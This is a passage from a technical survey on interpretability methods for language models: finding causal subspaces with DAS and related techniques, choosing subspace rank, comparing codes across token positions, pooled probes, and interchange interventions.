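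Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their causal model computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate variables with an accuracy of up to 100 per cent. When they assigned the variables to individual units instead, accuracy never exceeded 73 per cent, with chance at about 50. DAS can also score above chance on very wide untrained networks, so a high score needs controls.

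Since DAS works for one rank at a time, an activation with 1,024 numbers would in principle need 1,024 searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced these searches with a boundary b that the training adjusts together with R. In their method, Boundless DAS, each rotated coordinate i has a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable, this is essentially

m_i = sigmoid((b − i) / β),

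so coordinates well below the boundary have weights near 1 and those well above it have weights near 0. The swap becomes a weighted mixture,

h_new = R^T [(1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. During training β shrinks towards zero, which makes the boundary sharper, and for the final test all weights become exactly 0 or 1. The loss does not itself favour small subspaces, so the learned rank need not be the smallest that works.

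Wu and colleagues used this method to compare four causal models of how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. For example, with bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, Alpaca should say yes to 3.50 and no to 9.50. It answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Two of the causal models check whether the price is above the lower bound, and one of these also checks the upper bound. Both reached an accuracy of 85 per cent or more. The other two, one that computes the midpoint of the range and one that stores the range as a single unit, peaked at about 72 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent for a random rotation.

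All four causal models give the right answer on every unaltered prompt, so only the swaps could tell them apart. The comparison favours bound checks over the two alternatives tested, but it provides less evidence about explanations outside these four models.

### Splitting the whole space without labels

DAS can only find a variable that the researcher has thought of. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) tried to remove this limitation by using activations alone to divide the entire activation space into subspaces. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, is based on the idea that the values of a variable exclude one another, so if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob.

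To see why this helps, suppose that activations encode one of ten subjects and, independently, one of ten digits. A subspace that holds only the subject contains ten clusters of points, and each point has close neighbours. A subspace that mixes parts of both can contain a hundred clusters, so with the same number of points the nearest neighbour tends to be further away. The method therefore rotates the activations, cuts the coordinates into blocks and looks for the rotation that brings neighbours closest together within the blocks:

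minimise over R: (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), its nearest neighbour in block s).

Here ĥ_n^(s) is the part of the n-th rotated activation that falls in block s, and R must remain a rotation or reflection. Training starts with small blocks of equal size. From time to time, the method estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks and merges the pairs for which it exceeds a threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about the other. The method stops when no pair exceeds the threshold, so it also determines the number of subspaces and their ranks.

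Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose location earlier research had established, such as the previous token or the position of the subject. They swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has nearly all the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for a random rotation. They also used these tests to choose the method's settings, which somewhat inflates the 0.71. The effect was less concentrated for the subject's name, with a coefficient of 0.50 before any correction for the size of the subspaces.

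In one layer, separate subspaces seemed to hold the current token, the previous token, the current token's position in the text, and the topic. The method doesn't label the subspaces, so Huang and Hahn inferred what each one holds by collecting tokens whose activations point in similar directions within it and looking for what those tokens had in common.

They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as a text that gives Max Planck the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model repeated the text about 60 per cent of the time and otherwise tended to answer "Physics". When they took one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, whom the model can know nothing about, and inserted it at every position, the model always repeated the text. When they replaced only the first mention of the name with an invented one, which disrupts copying from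 the text, inserting the same subspace did not change how often the model used its own knowledge. A 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying instead.

This result is promising for an unsupervised method, but the smallest starting blocks had 32 dimensions. A variable with two or three values may need far fewer, so its block could also encode unrelated information.

### Choosing the rank

If the rank k is too low, the subspace misses part of the variable, and if it is too high, the swap also transfers other information. When k equals the activation dimension d, the swap replaces the whole activation. The usual solution is to fit subspaces at several ranks, score each on held-out counterfactual pairs, and choose the smallest rank beyond which accuracy barely improves. As when choosing a probe's layer, the reported accuracy should come from a fresh set of pairs. The held-out pairs must also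 distinguish the variable from the final answer, or replacing the whole activation will score well and the largest rank will look best.

*Finding Alignments* reports accuracy at several subspace sizes for the equality network with 16 hidden units. Accuracy was 88 per cent with one dimension per variable, 97 per cent with two and 100 per cent with eight. These figures are the best of three runs and were scored on the training pairs, so we can't tell from them whether the larger subspaces had begun to overfit.

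*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller example. They trained a small four-layer transformer on sequences of equations such as "pf = p, ee = n". The letters stand for elements of mathematical groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same set. Letters are reassigned to elements in each sequence, so the model has to solve a new equation using the ones before it.

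One strategy removes one set of letters from another to find the answer. The closure is the set of letters that appear to belong to the same group, for instance {p, e, f, a, n}. The cancellation set contains letters that cannot be the answer, because combining p with two different elements of its group must give two different results. If earlier equations rule out p, e, f and n, the answer must be the remaining letter, a.

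To find a subspace for the closure, Todd and colleagues built pairs of sequences in which combining the closure from one with the cancellation set from the other would leave a new answer. They then learned a subspace that produced this answer when they swapped it between the sequences at the equals sign just before the answer. They tried ten subspace sizes, from 2 to 32 dimensions, in several parts of the network. In the output of the last attention layer, about 16 dimensions were enough for at least 99 per cent accuracy on validation pairs. At the input to that layer, the best subspaces reached only about 70 per cent and needed more dimensions.

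The subspace's rank, 16, is also the number of letters in the model's vocabulary. This makes sense if the closure amounts to 16 yes-or-no facts, one for each letter. Probes on the subspace identified with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy whether a given letter belonged to the closure, which supports this interpretation. So the rank reflects how much information the variable has to express, and a single variable can need more than one dimension.

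Todd and colleagues' 16-dimensional subspace for the cancellation set levelled off at about 75 per cent accuracy, even with more training. Nearly all the failures involved an identity element, which leaves any letter it combines with unchanged. The model seems to solve those equations in another way. Without them, accuracy came close to 100 per cent. A plateau may therefore mean that the causal model fits only some of the prompts, in which case raising the rank won't help.

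A model may need several dimensions to represent even a single number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but that result does not establish that the model stores the count along a single direction.

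Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and took the principal components of the 150 means. The means lay on a twisting curve, and the first six components captured 95 per cent of their variance. They explain the shape as a compromise, because a straight line would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each count would use too many dimensions.

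The difference matters when we try to change the count. A simpler curve, a half circle from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0), shows why. The first coordinate rises all the way along it, so a linear probe on that coordinate does well. But if we copy only the first coordinate from the end of the curve to an activation in the middle, we get (1, 1), which is not on the curve and corresponds to no count.

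Gurnee and colleagues replaced the mean activation for the old character count with the mean for a new one, within the six-dimensional subspace and in three early layers. This changed where the model broke the line. They edited the last two tokens together, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. When they removed the subspace, predictions got worse mainly where a line break came next, so the subspace seems fairly specific to line breaking.

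Without a causal model to score against, the rank has to be chosen another way. Xu and colleagues shuffled the words separately in each layer 500 times to destroy any real correspondence, then kept the components whose eigenvalues exceeded those in 95 per cent of the shuffled versions. This gave the 1,180 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B. They also tried ranks from 64 to 2,048. Restoring the subspace recovered more of the model's performance as the rank rose, even past 1,180, but at 2,048 the subspaces from different contexts matched much less well. The chosen rank is therefore a trade-off between recovering performance and matching across contexts, and does not mark a clear point where the relevant information ends.

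### How the methods compare

The causal-variable track of the MIB benchmark compares DAS with several alternatives on five tasks. Two are multiple-choice, one about the colours of objects and one about school science. The others are two-digit addition, facts about cities, and sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model is tested on every task.

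Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with a learned mask that selects which features to swap. They applied the mask to the ordinary coordinates of the activation, to its principal components and to the features of sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, they swapped the full vector. The table below gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over the layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

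| Method | Position of the right option, colours | Position of the right option, science | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) | 69 (77) |
| Mask on coordinates | 57 (66) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) | 64 (69) |
| Mask on principal components | 65 (76) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) | 65 (78) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 56 (66) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) | 64 (73) |
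| Full vector | 49 (69) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) | 52 (61) |

Interpreting these scores requires the full-vector baseline. In the multiple-choice tasks, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base prompt, with letters A to D, and second in the source prompt, with letters W to Z. Moving the position from source to base should produce B, and moving the letter should produce X. When the target is the letter, swapping the full vector scores 100 per cent in the best layer of all three models that did the colour task, so a perfect score there is not evidence for a particular subspace. When the target is the position, the same baseline reaches only 69 per cent in Llama on the colour task, while DAS reaches 93 per cent, so DAS has separated the position from the letter, which the full vector moves together.

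The city task also tests whether a swap changes only the intended attribute. Half the prompts are about the attribute the swap should change, and half are about one it should leave unchanged. A method that changes everything, or nothing, would score about 50 per cent. The full vector averages 52 per cent for continents, and even DAS averages only 69, so its subspaces still often change other attributes or fail to change the right one.

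DAS has the best average in most of the comparisons, as expected, since it constructs its directions to maximise this score. The masks also learn from the causal model but can only choose among existing features. However, masked principal components do slightly better for continents in Llama in the best layer, and DAS comes behind all three masks for the carry in Gemma. The colour task has only about 100 training examples and 50 in each test set, so gaps of a few points there mean little. A clearer result is that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates in most of the comparisons, so they seem to be a poor place to start for someone who already has a variable in mind.

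*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, submitting two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. The simpler one passes the rotated features through tanh, a function that squeezes large values, and the other adds a small neural network.

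On the city task, the simpler extension raised Llama's average accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. The version with the extra network did about equally well. The gains were small on the colour task, and there were none on the carry, where the simpler extension scored 53 per cent and plain DAS scored 54. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that the carry might have a nonlinear form. This result doesn't support that idea, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the team submitted only the simpler extension for this variable.

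Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear methods may construct a variable that the model does not have. The simpler extension did as well as the more flexible one, which reduces this concern, but the gains on the city task still need controls for it.

### Most searches cover one position

Almost all of these results come from a subspace at a single token. Mueller and colleagues tried the last token in each task and one other position: the letter of the correct option for multiple choice, the end of the second number for addition, and the end of the city's name for cities. In each layer, they kept the position that scored best. Wu and colleagues examined a run of tokens in the price task, but applied the rotation to one token at a time. Geiger and colleagues, working with an older language model called BERT, searched only the special token the model uses for classification.

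They gave the size of the rotation matrix as the reason. BERT's activation at each token has 768 numbers, so the rotation for one token has about 590,000 entries. Joining the activations of 20 tokens into one long vector would bring this to 236 million. For Alpaca, with 4,096 numbers per token, the figure would rise from 16.8 million to 6.7 billion, almost as many as the model has parameters. Size is less of an obstacle when learning only the k directions of interest, as Todd and colleagues do. Sixteen directions across 20 tokens in Alpaca would take about 1.3 million numbers.

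Success at one position therefore does not show whether other positions hold copies, and failure is even harder to interpret. If 20 tokens each carry the full goal, swapping it at any one of them may not change the output. Because DAS learns only from changes in the output, it could return a low score at each of the 20 tokens, just as it would if the model did not represent the goal at all.

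## Reading the variable from several positions together

Reading several positions together is a next step that takes little compute, because it needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt and no interventions. It can show whether the positions represent the variable in the same form, and whether reading them together predicts the variable more accurately than reading the best single position.

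### Training at one position and testing at another

Suppose one probe recovers Mara's goal from the activation at "she" and another recovers it at "turned". We can test whether the two positions encode the goal in the same way by applying each probe, unchanged, at the other position. Doing this for every pair of positions gives a square table of accuracies, with each probe's accuracy at its own training position on the diagonal.

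Neuroscientists use the same design with moments instead of tokens and call it temporal generalisation. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, a study of how the brain processes speech, compares the diagonal of the table with its rows. If information stays readable for a long time but each decoder works only briefly, the code is changing. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* concludes that two moments use different codes only if each decoder succeeds at its own moment and fails at the other.

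Even then, failure is weaker evidence than success. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* points out that the inference assumes stable noise. In a language model, average activations also differ between positions, which can put a probe's threshold in the wrong place. Subtracting each position's mean corrects this without labels.

A probe trained at one position can also rely on a part of the signal that changes at another. Suppose the harbour adds (1, 3) to the activation at "she" and (1, −3) at "turned", the station adds the opposite, and later layers read only the first number. A probe trained at "she" will point along (1, 3). Its score for the harbour at "turned" is 1 − 9 = −8, so it gets every case there wrong, although the first number gives the goal at both positions. A probe trained on examples from both positions would rely on the first number. If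 one joint probe does as well at each position as the separate probes do, the positions share a readable direction, even if the separate probes failed to transfer.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model's representation of factuality can actually reverse. In Gemma 3 27B, they fitted a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, the non-factual answers scored higher along that direction. Including such prompts in the data used to fit the direction made it more robust, and it stayed roughly stable for general science questions. But it still reversed for questions about machine consciousness over a conversation on that topic.

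Unlike accuracy at chance, accuracy far below chance means that the direction still carries information, but with the opposite sign. The label may also be out of date. If the model is playing a role, the answer that counts as true in the conversation may have changed.

### Comparing subspaces by their angles

Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the standard way to compute them. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of U^T V are the cosines of the angles. Averaging their squares gives a single score for two subspaces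 of rank k,

overlap = (1/k) ‖U^T V‖²,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the ranks differ, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the smaller one, so a score of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

According to *Keep It CALM* (2026), two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. The floor and a wall of a room share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so the cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0 and their overlap is 0.5. This is below the average of 0.67 for random planes in three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the average for random planes is about 0.0005.

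Some papers average the cosines without squaring them, which raises the baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this for subspaces that DAS found in Llama on different tasks, and compares the averages with those for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. In 4,096 dimensions, such random pairs would average about 0.05 by this measure and 0.004 by the squared one. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the tasks' answers overlapped far more than random ones did.

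Random subspaces are a weak baseline, though. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so any two subspaces fitted to them tend to overlap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how much a model's persona subspaces overlap across domains of text, and did the same for writing style. The style subspaces overlapped more, so the size of the persona overlap could not show anything special about personas. For Mara's goal, a similar control would be to compare subspaces for an unrelated variable, such as sentence length, at the same two positions.

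The angles between subspaces also don't measure how values are arranged within them. A model could use the same plane at two positions but swap the directions for the harbour and the station. The overlap would be 1, but a probe trained at one position and tested at the other would mislabel each place as the other, so it makes sense to report both overlap and transfer.

### Why shared weights favour a common code

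An attention head computes its readouts v_j = W h_j with the same matrix W at every token position j. The head can pick up the goal from whichever token holds it only if the goal lies along directions that W passes on. The matrix that turns final activations into next-token scores is also the same at every position.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Suppose a single direction w gives a feature's value as w · h in every context. If two contexts have the same value, their vectors h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information this readout uses therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

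The premise assumes that a single readout works at every position, which is already most of the conclusion. Shared weights make a common code efficient but don't guarantee one, because a model with many heads could use one head for goals stated at the top of a prompt and another for goals restated at the end. Saurez and colleagues also note that the theorem may not cover features that work by directing attention, which could include the binding labels that connect names with countries.

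Their experiments provide some support for this. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output with an MLP. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. With other random seeds, the model developed a code that a linear probe could read. A nonlinear readout thus seems to remove some of the pressure towards linear codes.

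In LLaMA3-8B, descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" were classified by projecting their activations onto directions given by the activations for class names such as "France". This method required no training and correctly classified 83 per cent of descriptions of five countries and 52 per cent of sentences expressing six emotions. The representations of a named country and a described one evidently have much in common. Each figure comes from whichever of the model's 1,024 attention heads did best on that task, so both are somewhat inflated.

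### When the code depends on the role

A common code causes trouble when one vector has to hold two values of the same kind. If Mara has left the station and wants to reach the harbour, adding the vectors for the two places does not record which is which. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that models solve this by tying each value, or filler, to a role:

h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i.

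Here f is the vector for a place and r the vector for a role, such as goal or starting point. The tensor product f ⊗ r contains every product of a number in f with a number in r. To recover the filler of role j, one multiplies by a vector u that has dot product 1 with r_j and 0 with every other role:

Σ f_i (r_i · u) = f_j.

(In the full account, a further linear map takes these products into the model's activation space.)

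This account predicts the angles. The dot product of two such terms is

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′).

If the role vectors have length 1, every principal cosine between the subspace for goals and the subspace for starting points is therefore r · r′, up to sign. If the role vectors are perpendicular, the overlap is 0 and a probe for one role performs at chance on the other, even though both roles use the same place vectors. If they are 60 degrees apart, every cosine is 0.5, the overlap is 0.25, and a probe transfers at half strength.

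So two codes can be related even if their subspaces overlap little. One can fit a rotation from one subspace to the other on some places and test it on others. If the roles share their fillers, the rotation should also work for the new places. Probes that give each entity its own slot use a similar idea.

The evidence in *A Unifying Perspective* comes from sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In three language models, an approximation of this form captured over 60 per cent of the variance in activations at the full stop. Probes built from one shared set of word vectors and a separate u for each role largely matched probes trained separately for each role.

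That match is weaker evidence than it looks. In the version used for interventions, each word gets 128 numbers, but there are only 82 words and three roles, so the linear map could fit just as well by giving every word an unrelated vector in every role. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because the approximation generalised to word-role pairs missing from its training data. However, these results concern several roles inside one vector, not the same role at several positions.

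*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a clearer case of separate subspaces in the brain. Monkeys saw three of six targets and, after a delay, had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, prefrontal activity split into three nearly perpendicular subspaces, one for each place in the sequence. A decoder for the first target would work poorly for the second, although the six targets had the same hexagonal layout in both subspaces.

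### Two examples of spread

Codes can be compared only if the variable can be read from single positions, and sometimes it can't. Let the goal g and another quantity e each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose position 1 holds g + e and position 2 holds −e.

| g | e | Position 1 (g + e) | Position 2 (−e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
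| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Position 1 determines the goal when it holds 2 or −2. When it holds 0, which is half the time, we have to guess, so the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. Position 2 on its own is unrelated to the goal and gives 50 per cent. Their sum is g, so reading them together gives 100 per cent. Position 2 lets us read the goal even when position 1 holds 0, but someone who probed the positions one by one would conclude that the variable is partly represented at the first and absent from the second.

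Now suppose position 1 holds e and position 2 holds g × e. Each number is +1 or −1 equally often for either goal, so either position alone predicts the goal with only 50 per cent accuracy. A linear probe on both positions doesn't recover the goal either, because the two numbers are equal when g = +1 and differ when g = −1, and no straight line separates those cases. A well-placed line can get three of the four combinations right, but logistic regression on balanced data won't find it, because its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. Multiplying the two numbers recovers the goal every time, because e × (g × e) = g.

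### Mean pooling, attention probes and concatenation

There are three common ways to give a probe several positions at once. Mean pooling averages the activations and applies a linear probe to the result:

m = (1/T) Σ_t h_t.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the form

score = Σ_t α_t (v · h_t), with α_t = softmax over t of (q · h_t + b t).

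Training adjusts q, which picks out tokens by their content, b, which favours early or late tokens, and v, which reads the variable. A probe with several heads adds up several such scores. Concatenation joins the activations into one long vector, which gives each position its own weights:

score = Σ_t w_t · h_t.

It requires the same number of matched positions in every prompt. The other two can handle texts of any length.

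The next table shows which methods can recover g in every case when each of two positions holds a single number.

| Positions 1 and 2 | Best single position | Mean pooling | Attention, one head | Attention, two heads | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and g | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g and −g | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g + e and −e | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g + e and e | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
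| e and g × e | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Mean pooling fails in the second row because the copies cancel, as might happen when averaging over a conversation in which a direction reverses. It fails in the fourth row because the second number has to be subtracted. With real activations, mean pooling can work in the fourth row if the two positions use different directions, because the probe can then give those directions opposite weights.

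The attention probe in the last row is not linear in the activations, although people often think of attention probes as linear. Its readout v is linear, but its weights α_t depend on the activations. A head with a large positive q returns the larger of the two numbers, and a head with a large negative q returns the smaller. Their difference is 0 when g = +1 and 2 when g = −1. So an attention probe with several heads can succeed even if the positions don't hold parts that add up to the variable, because the probe may be doing the comparison itself. Only a joint intervention can show whether the model makes that comparison too.

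Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also use covariance pooling, which averages products of activations:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (L^T h_t)(R^T h_t)^T,

where L and R are learned matrices. This captures information that plain averages miss. But both factors in each product come from the same token, so it can't solve our second example. There it computes (e² + (g × e)²)/2, which is always 1. Squaring the mean does work, because ((e + g × e)/2)² = (1 + g)/2. The order of multiplying and averaging therefore decides whether a probe can detect a relation between positions.

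*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested products on real activations, for a concept that depends on a sentence's subject and verb. One probe received the vectors at both words and the product of each pair of matching coordinates, 3,072 numbers in all, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.730. Another combined the scores of five simple probes with a quadratic formula, which took nine numbers, and reached 0.863. The first probe may have done worse partly because it multiplied only matching coordinates. With 1,024 numbers per vector, there are over a million possible pairs, and the relevant product may involve different coordinates at the two words. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the five simple probes had training of their own.

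A more powerful option is to let the tokens interact before pooling. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) orders pooling methods from fixed averages, to a single learned weighting, to full multi-head self-attention. A probe with self-attention is a small transformer layer, so it can compute many relations that the model may never compute.

The best method varies by task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in text, while max pooling, which takes the highest value along each direction, worked best for social and governance themes. EleutherAI found that mean pooling generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly did better than mean pooling on the first collection, but were not clearly better than the last token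 on the second. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by making b very large, but training isn't guaranteed to find that solution.

Dilution explains part of these differences. Suppose only one of 20 positions encodes the goal, and each position has independent noise, small enough that a probe at the right position would score 98 per cent. Averaging all 20 positions reduces accuracy to about 67 per cent. If instead all 20 encode the goal, but with enough noise that a probe at any one of them scores 69 per cent, averaging raises accuracy to about 99 per cent. Low accuracy after mean pooling therefore doesn't rule out that a single token encodes the variable clearly.

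### Making the comparison fair

A pooled probe may beat a single-position probe only because it has more parameters. The table below lists the parameter counts for three goals, 20 tokens and 4,096 numbers per activation.

| Probe | Trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Single position, or mean pooling | 12,291 |
| Attention, one head | 16,385 |
| Attention, eight heads | 131,080 |
| Concatenation | 245,763 |

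Reducing each activation to its 204 leading principal components before concatenation lowers the number of trainable parameters to 12,243. This reduction may discard the variable, so it is also worth enlarging the single-position probe instead. With a hidden layer of 60 units, that probe has 246,003 parameters. If a probe on the full concatenated activations still does better, its parameter count does not explain the advantage.

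Some controls matter more for pooled probes than for single-position probes. A probe on the whole prompt also reads the word "harbour", so the tokens that name the goal have to be left out, and the probe should again fail on the embedding layer. A model with random weights is also a useful baseline, because it mixes information between tokens without having learned anything. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that pooled probes on such a model still beat chance, though they did far worse than probes on the trained model. In the same experiments, plain averaging did poorly, while softmax weighting often put most of the weight on a single token. It is therefore worth checking the learned weights before describing a variable as spread across positions.

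Even if the pooled probe outperforms single-position probes in a fair comparison, the positions may hold noisy copies of the variable rather than different parts of it, because averaging noisy copies also improves accuracy. To distinguish the two cases, one can check how the scores at two positions vary together among prompts with the same goal. If the positions hold copies with independent noise, the scores will be uncorrelated. If they hold g + e and −e, one score will rise by the same amount as the other falls. A strong negative correlation is therefore a sign that one position corrects the other.

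### Averaging over generated tokens

Some of the most detailed evidence for pooling comes from text a model generates. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 image captions, without the images, to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They recorded the final-layer activations at 128 generated tokens and tried several ways of reducing them to one vector per caption.

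They measured how similar the vectors for each pair of captions were, without training a probe, and compared these similarities with those between the images, as represented by the image model DINOv2. They scored the agreement with a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) that is around 0 for unrelated sets and 1 for identical ones. They also measured what share of each caption's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

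| Vector for each caption | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the generated tokens | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Maximum along each coordinate | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single token | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The mean clearly outperformed the best token, even though that token was chosen as the best of 128. The pattern also held for longer texts and other models. Averaging over the prompt gave only 0.184, no better than late tokens in the prompt. Averaging over layers did not beat the best layer. The alignment disappeared when Wang and colleagues shuffled which captions were paired with which images.

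They conclude that different tokens carry complementary information, but the experiment does not rule out that the tokens carry noisy copies of the same content. In one control, adding random noise to the mean lowered the alignment only when captions and images were correctly paired. This shows that averaging does not create agreement where none exists, but averaging 128 noisy copies could also raise the score. Mixing the vectors from three separately generated texts improved alignment too, so the benefit doesn't depend on the model dividing a record among the tokens of one text.

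The words themselves may account for some of the gain. Final-layer activations mainly serve to predict the next token, so their mean may act partly as a list of the words in the description. This can't be the whole explanation, because the result depends on which model reads the text. When gpt-oss-20b processed Qwen's text, averaging more tokens no longer improved alignment steadily. CKA measures how well the vectors capture scenes overall, so a similar test for a goal would need labels and a trained probe.

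### Does each text have its own subspace?

Mara's goal stays the same throughout a text, but so do the topic, the language and the layout. A probe trained on some tokens of a text and tested on others can therefore score well by using these features to identify the text and match it to its label. The same problem affects searches for persistent directions. For a direction u, one can correlate u · h_t with u · h_(t+k) over many texts and find the distance k at which the correlation fades. This can suggest candidate directions but can't identify what they represent, because directions for a stored goal and for legal boilerplate should both persist over long distances.

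The extreme version of this worry is that every text occupies its own subspace, so that pooling within a text mostly captures which text it is. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) seems to support this, though tailcalled describes the finding as a kind of null result. For each text, tailcalled stacked the activations from all layers and tokens and found their leading directions, then restricted the layers to writing in those directions, keeping just enough of them for the model to predict the text as well as before. One short text needed 1,886 of 4,096 dimensions. Among four texts, the overlaps between subspaces were within about 1 per cent of what random subspaces would give.

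However, even two random subspaces of rank 1,886 have an expected overlap of 0.46. A larger run, with 1,291 generated texts, suggests that the subspaces are not random. The least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half the texts, and the most-used to nearly all. If the subspaces were random and independent, these counts would differ by at most about 72 texts across all directions. So the texts share some directions much more than chance predicts, although this may be partly because most of them were maths exercises. A small set of shared directions would barely change the overlap between two subspaces with nearly 2,000 dimensions each.

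Short texts can also seem to have their own subspaces just because they supply few activations. At a single layer, 80 tokens span at most 80 dimensions, and another 80 tokens will span different ones even if the texts don't differ systematically. A fairer test splits each text in two and compares the halves with each other and with halves of other texts, using equal numbers of tokens and equal ranks. A text has its own subspace only if its halves overlap more with each other than with halves of other texts. tailcalled did not run this comparison, so the claim remains open.

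Each text should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Subtracting each text's average activation would remove the goal along with other features of the text, because the goal is constant within the text. Counterfactual pairs that change only the goal avoid this problem, because subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of what belongs to the text and keeps what depends on the goal.

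## Swapping the subspace at one position and at many

A pooled probe can compute a relation between positions that the model never computes itself. To learn what the model uses, we have to change its activations and let it continue from there. Interchange interventions do this. If b and s are the activations at matching positions in the base and source runs, a swap within the subspace that P projects onto gives

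h′ = b + P(s − b).

For example, let the subspace be the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), with b = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 0.5). The dot product with u is 2 for b and −0.2 for s, so the swap has to move b by −2.2 along u:

h′ = (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, −0.76).

The new activation has the source's value along u. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it keeps the base's value of −1 instead of taking the source's 1.1, so anything the model stores in that direction is unchanged. Replacing the whole vector would have changed both values.

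A swap becomes a test once a causal model predicts its result. In the addition task of Mueller and colleagues, if the subspace holds the carry, swapping in its value from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32. The answer should change to 77 if the subspace holds the finished answer, and stay at 42 if the model doesn't use the subspace.

If two sums have the same carry, swapping it should not change the answer. For example, 38 + 46 and 17 + 25 both have a carry, so moving the carry from the first sum into the second should leave the answer at 42. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) scores pairs where the variable changes (sensitivity) separately from pairs where it stays the same (invariance), because swapping a subspace that doesn't affect the model's output gives the right result on every invariance pair.

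### Growing the set of positions

A joint intervention applies the same formula at every position i in a chosen set S:

h′_i = b_i + P_i (s_i − b_i) for i in S, and h′_i = b_i elsewhere.

The projections P_i can be the same if the positions share a code, or different if they don't. When the set spans several layers, the edits start at the lowest layer, and each later edit acts on activations that the earlier ones have changed.

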